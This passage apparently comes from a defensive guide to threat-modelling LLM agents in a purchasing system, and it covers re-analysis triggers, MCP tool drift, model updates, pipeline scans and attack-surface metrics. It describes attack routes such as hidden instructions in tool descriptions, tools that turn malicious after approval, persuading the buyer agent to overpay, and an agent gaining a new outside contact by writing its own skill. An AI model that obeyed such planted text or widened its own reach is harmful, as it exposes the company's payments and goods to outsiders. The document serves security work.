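Suppose a supplier cannot deliver a pallet of paper, and B works out how to book a van through a shipping service, D. The paper arrives on time, and B saves the method as a skill in K. The diagram now needs one more outside party and two more flows, B-D and D-B. An outside party has two cells and a flow has three, so the total rises to

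100 + 2 + 2 × 3 = 108

Text in D's replies can also affect a payment in two steps, D-B and B-P, which gives outside parties a tenth route to a payment. D makes a new harm possible too, because someone could have the company's goods sent to the wrong address. This harm also has ten routes, because each of the nine old routes could end in a shipping order instead of a payment order, and a misleading payment reference from P could have the same effect. B's shipping orders are a fifth control action, which adds four questions to the search for accidents.

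An analyst could probably work through all this in a day, but would first have to find out that the skill exists. Van Landuyt, Pasquale and colleagues write in *Threat modeling at run time* that teams usually model threats once and rarely revise the result because they see revision as too slow and costly. Sion, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2021) warn in *Automated Threat Analysis and Management in a Continuous Integration Pipeline* that a single analysis at the start quickly becomes outdated.

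### Limiting the changes or repeating the analysis

One strategy is to decide in advance what the agents may change and analyse that whole range once. The company could let B use only approved services, fix the roles of all four agents and let only a person start a new one. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits. Because B writes its own code, B's machine must block connections to any address not on the approved list.

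The analyst may be able to cover the whole range with one diagram. Suppose the company approves five optional services like D. B could be using any of 2⁵ = 32 combinations of them, but the analyst needs only the largest diagram, with 100 + 5 × 8 = 140 cells, because it contains every element and route of the smaller ones. This doesn't work for parts that protect the system. A diagram without the auditor A has fewer cells but describes a less safe system, so the limits must also state which parts have to stay.

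Fixed limits work even if nobody is watching, but the company has to analyse services B may never use, and B cannot adopt a better service that nobody thought of. The analyst also has to foresee the conditions in which the system will operate. In Van Landuyt and colleagues' example of a ship, someone who wants to find a particular container through the port's computer system is a threat only while the ship is docked, and a false distress signal is a threat only at sea. They consider a full list of such conditions impractical for some systems.

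The other strategy is to let the system change and repeat the analysis when it does. This puts the effort into changes that happen, and each repeat can be small. One participant in *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), an interview study, analyses a new system in full but later examines only added components and those they affect. Another uses the source code's version history to find changes. Most participants repeated their analysis in some way, but they had no common approach. The weakness of repeating the analysis is delay, since B might use D for weeks before anyone examines it.

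The purchasing company can combine the two by setting strict limits on changes that would be hard to notice or undo.

| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| B writes a skill that uses only approved services | K accepts it, and an analyst reads a sample each month |
| B writes a skill that contacts a new service | The skill waits until an analyst has filled in the new cells and traced the new routes |
| A tool's maker changes its description or the input it accepts | B keeps the old version until someone approves the new one |
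| An agent tries to start another agent or raise a spending limit | The software refuses, and only a person can make the change |

Limits also make changes easier to notice. If B's machine blocks unknown addresses, B's first attempt to contact D fails and leaves a log entry. The analyst can then examine D before it sends B anything.

### What should trigger a new pass

Six kinds of change in the system call for a new review of the inventory. The company can detect most of them by comparing its current settings and traces with its first inventory, but each comparison misses some changes.

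| Trigger | How to detect it | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or changed tool description | Compare the tools and their content hashes with the approved ones | A tool that behaves differently under the same description |
| New agent | Compare the agents and keys in the traces with the register | An agent that sends no traces or uses B's key |
| Model update | Compare the model's version with the approved one | A provider's change under the same version name |
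| New kind of memory write | Record the source and type of every entry in M and K | An instruction that R files as an ordinary supplier detail |
| Widened permission | Compare access rules, keys and spending limits with the approved ones | A new use for a permission the agent already had |
| New outside party | Compare network destinations with the diagram | A different company behind a familiar address |

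Other triggers come from outside the company and don't show up in its settings. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) recommends an update after a security incident, including one at another company if the same attack might work on the company's own system. It also mentions changes in the surrounding software, such as Microsoft's Recall feature, which can record messages that an application otherwise stores only in encrypted form. New editions of the catalogues are also triggers, since they can add entries. Microsoft added seven failure modes to its catalogue after a year. A yearly review can catch changes that the other triggers missed.

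#### Changes to tools

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, and 40.6 per cent had done so "silently", changing their description or address but keeping the same identifiers. A reworded description counts as a silent change, so many of these were probably harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2 per cent) had moved to a different host under the same name. Some may only have changed hosting provider, but a client could not tell, because MCP does not notify it of the move. The registry does not record tool definitions, so the company has to save its own copies.

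Asking a person to approve every change would be tedious. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, studied 604 releases of 39 MCP servers to find a better rule. A tool's input schema lists the arguments it accepts and their permitted values. In one release, the schema for a tool that runs commands gained an argument for choosing which program interprets them. Every old request still worked, so a developer would call the change compatible. But a company that had written its safety rules for one interpreter could no longer rely on them.

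| When a person must approve the tool again | Approvals | Compatible changes that widened the input and passed unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The input schema or description changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| An old request might stop working | 617 | 412 |
| The agent might be able to send something new | 645 | 0 |

The researchers propose the last rule, which needs only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule. The compatibility rule requires approval for changes that break requests but lets wider permissions through. The researchers used the proposed rule's own check to count the 412 changes, so its result of zero is not independent evidence. In a separate benchmark with exact answers, an earlier version of the rule missed 27 of 330 widening changes, and the corrected version missed none. Every rule also required approval for 907 new tools.

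The proposed rule does not cover descriptions, which can contain hidden instructions. If the company also reviewed tools whose description alone had changed, it would need at least 645 + (2,004 − 1,197) = 1,452 approvals. That is still fewer than 2,004, and software could filter out trivial edits such as spelling corrections. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that required new approval when a tool's input widened, though they could not determine this for two of them.

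The company should compare each new version with the last one a person approved, because small changes add up. *MCP-38* lists gradual drift as a form of rug pull. In a two-step version that Ameur and colleagues tested, one update lets a tool accept undeclared fields, and a second declares a dangerous one. The second update looks harmless when compared only with the first, because the tool already accepted that field.

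None of these rules detects a tool that changes its behaviour but keeps its schema. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper program that keeps its name and version number but starts uploading financial documents. A probe can sometimes catch this by sending a tool the same request at intervals and comparing the replies. *ProbeID* (2026) did this with tools on 16 servers and found seven whose behaviour had changed although every server's recorded version was the same. In a test with tools that turned bad after approval, a check of this kind reduced corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent. Probes work best for tools that should always give the same answer. A different reply from a service that quotes toner prices proves little, because those prices are supposed to change.

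#### A different buyer in the same diagram

Agents can also change while all 31 original elements stay in place. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) attributes such drift to causes including feedback, updated document indexes, changed settings and vendor updates. For example, B may gradually learn to accept the first price it hears. The diagram, permissions and tools are the same, but suppliers can now influence B more easily. An analyst who once rated "S persuades B to overpay" as unlikely would have to raise that rating.

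A change of model can have the same effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers may alter a model's weights, safety policies or supporting software without changing the address that customers use. It proposes a gate, a set of safety and performance tests that an update must pass before a company adopts it. This works well if the provider lets customers stay on a fixed version. Otherwise the update takes effect before the company can test it, and the company can only run the tests often enough to detect the change soon afterward.

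The purchasing company could give a test copy of B, with the current contents of M and K but no real payment key, the same 20 purchases every week. If B has picked up a bad habit that appears in 5 per cent of purchases, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so a single week's tests may well miss it. They would almost certainly miss a hidden trigger that depends on one odd delivery code. Figures from real purchases add useful evidence, such as the share that B made without a second quote. A sudden rise should trigger a new pass even if nobody can find a change that explains it.

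### Threat models in the build pipeline

A build pipeline runs automatic checks when a developer proposes a change to a program. If the threat model is a file stored with the code, the pipeline can check it too. Van Landuyt and colleagues mention two tools for this. With pytm, the model is a short program, and with threatspec, developers write notes about threats in the code they are working on.

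The purchasing company's file could contain its elements, flows, cells and the reason for each answer. When a new flow appears, a program can create the empty cells and list the routes that use the flow. The program can also reopen old answers if the analyst has written the reasons as conditions that software can test. For instance, it can reopen the cell for tampering with O-A if the settings show that A has moved to another machine.

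TITO, the scanner that labels threats with MAESTRO's layers, already runs in such pipelines. It can block a proposed change if it finds a critical threat. It can compare the new code with the old and report only the threats the change introduces, which saves a lot of reading, because one scan of a moderately complex agent produced 204 recommendations. According to the Cloud Security Alliance article about TITO, teams that use these comparisons add validation and permission checks earlier. The article gives no measurements of this, and one of its two writers works on the tool. It therefore shows that the approach is practical, but not that it prevents attacks.

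Scanning proposed code also misses most of what the agents learn. B's shipping skill would never reach the pipeline, because no developer proposed it. The company can fix this by making K accept new skills only through the pipeline. B would submit the skill, and a program would compare the addresses and tools in its code with the diagram. This check would be too slow for every note R writes to M, but the company could still use it for new types of note.

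Van Landuyt and colleagues suggest going further and building the diagram automatically from a running system, by combining the design, the record of what runs on which machine, and logs of interactions. They present this as a research agenda, and one open problem is how to judge whether such a diagram is complete.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends running red-team tests in the pipeline as well. A developer could then see when a new prompt makes an old attack work again. Each test needs several runs, because an attack that succeeds one time in ten will usually fail in a single run.

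### Measuring whether the surface has grown

A company that updates its list every month may want to know whether its system is becoming easier to attack. The number of cells is a poor guide, since a harmless new flow adds as many as a dangerous one. Manadhata and Wing (2005), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, proposed a measure for comparing one version of a system with another. It covers methods (the routines that receive or send data), channels (the connections an attacker can use) and data (the stored items an attacker can read or change). Each item contributes

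damage potential / attacker effort

and the result is three totals, one for each type. The table applies this to the shipping skill, with invented scores from 1 to 5.

| New item | Type | Damage | Effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill code that handles D's replies and can order payments | Method | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Connection to D | Channel | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Carrier details saved in K | Data | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

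All three totals rise, so the new version has a larger attack surface whatever the old totals were. But suppose the company also removes old supplier details from M, and the data total falls by 2 instead of rising. Whether the system is safer then depends on how much the company cares about data compared with methods and channels, which the metric does not determine.

The weights are easier to set for ordinary software than for agents. For ordinary software, an analyst can estimate damage from a program's permissions, and effort from the kind of account an attacker would need. An outsider may already have all the access needed to attack an agent, so most of the effort goes into finding words that persuade it. If a model update makes B easier to persuade, the effort in the first row can suddenly fall from 2 to 1, which doubles the row's contribution to 5 with no change to the code. Damage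 is also hard to score, because B may persuade other agents to use their permissions, and a false note in M can affect many later tasks.

Measured success rates could replace some of this guesswork, but they need frequent updates. In Malla and Siby's tests of a single agent, the false-fix attack worked far more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on its successor, so a score based on the older model would have been much too high for the newer one.

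*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses a simpler measure for agents. At each step of a task, it counts the visible medium- and high-risk tools, and separately counts those the agent is not authorised to use at that point. For example, B does not need the payment tool while it compares prices, and hiding it then would lower the count. A weighted version distinguishes a tool that transfers money from one that edits a calendar entry. The paper also measures how often an agent lacks a tool it needs, since a company could otherwise get a perfect score by hiding every tool.

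These counts are easy to track from month to month and show whether limits on the agents are holding, but they cover only what is visible to the model. If B's code can still open the file with the payment key, hiding the payment tool lowers the count without removing the danger. The most useful report for the purchasing company would probably be a short list of items added, removed or reweighted, with the totals as a secondary check.

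### Attackers who adapt

Attackers also change, often in response to the company's defences. In their wireless-network simulations, Dey and colleagues treat the threat model as the outcome of a contest. The attacker has a limited budget to divide among five kinds of target. In their model, the attacker does best by pushing one target to breaking point before spending anything on the next, starting with targets whose work the rest of the network cannot easily take over. In the purchasing system, B is an obvious target of this kind because only B can pay.

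The defender in these simulations recalculates the ranking as conditions change. When an exposure score passes an alarm level, the software adjusts the defence slightly. If no small adjustments are left, it schedules a larger change to the network. In a simulation where the network gradually lost its spare capacity, this kept the average score about 37 per cent lower than with no adjustments. The researchers defined the score themselves and tested it in their own simulator, so the figure is weak evidence about real attacks, and weaker still about attacks on language-model agents.

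The two speeds of response would still suit the purchasing company. It could immediately lower B's daily spending limit or hold all new skills, and later rebuild the way R writes to M. But an automatic response is also an attack surface. A competitor who learned that three suspicious e-mails stop all purchases could send three on the morning of an important order. The company could let software tighten limits for an hour and require a person's approval to keep them tight for longer.

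Attackers can also adapt to the company's reviews. A malicious toolmaker who knows that the company examines every changed schema will change the tool's behaviour without changing its schema. If the company sends the same probe every Monday, the toolmaker can make the tool answer that request correctly. The company should therefore vary its probes and run some full reviews at random times, including on parts that no trigger has flagged.
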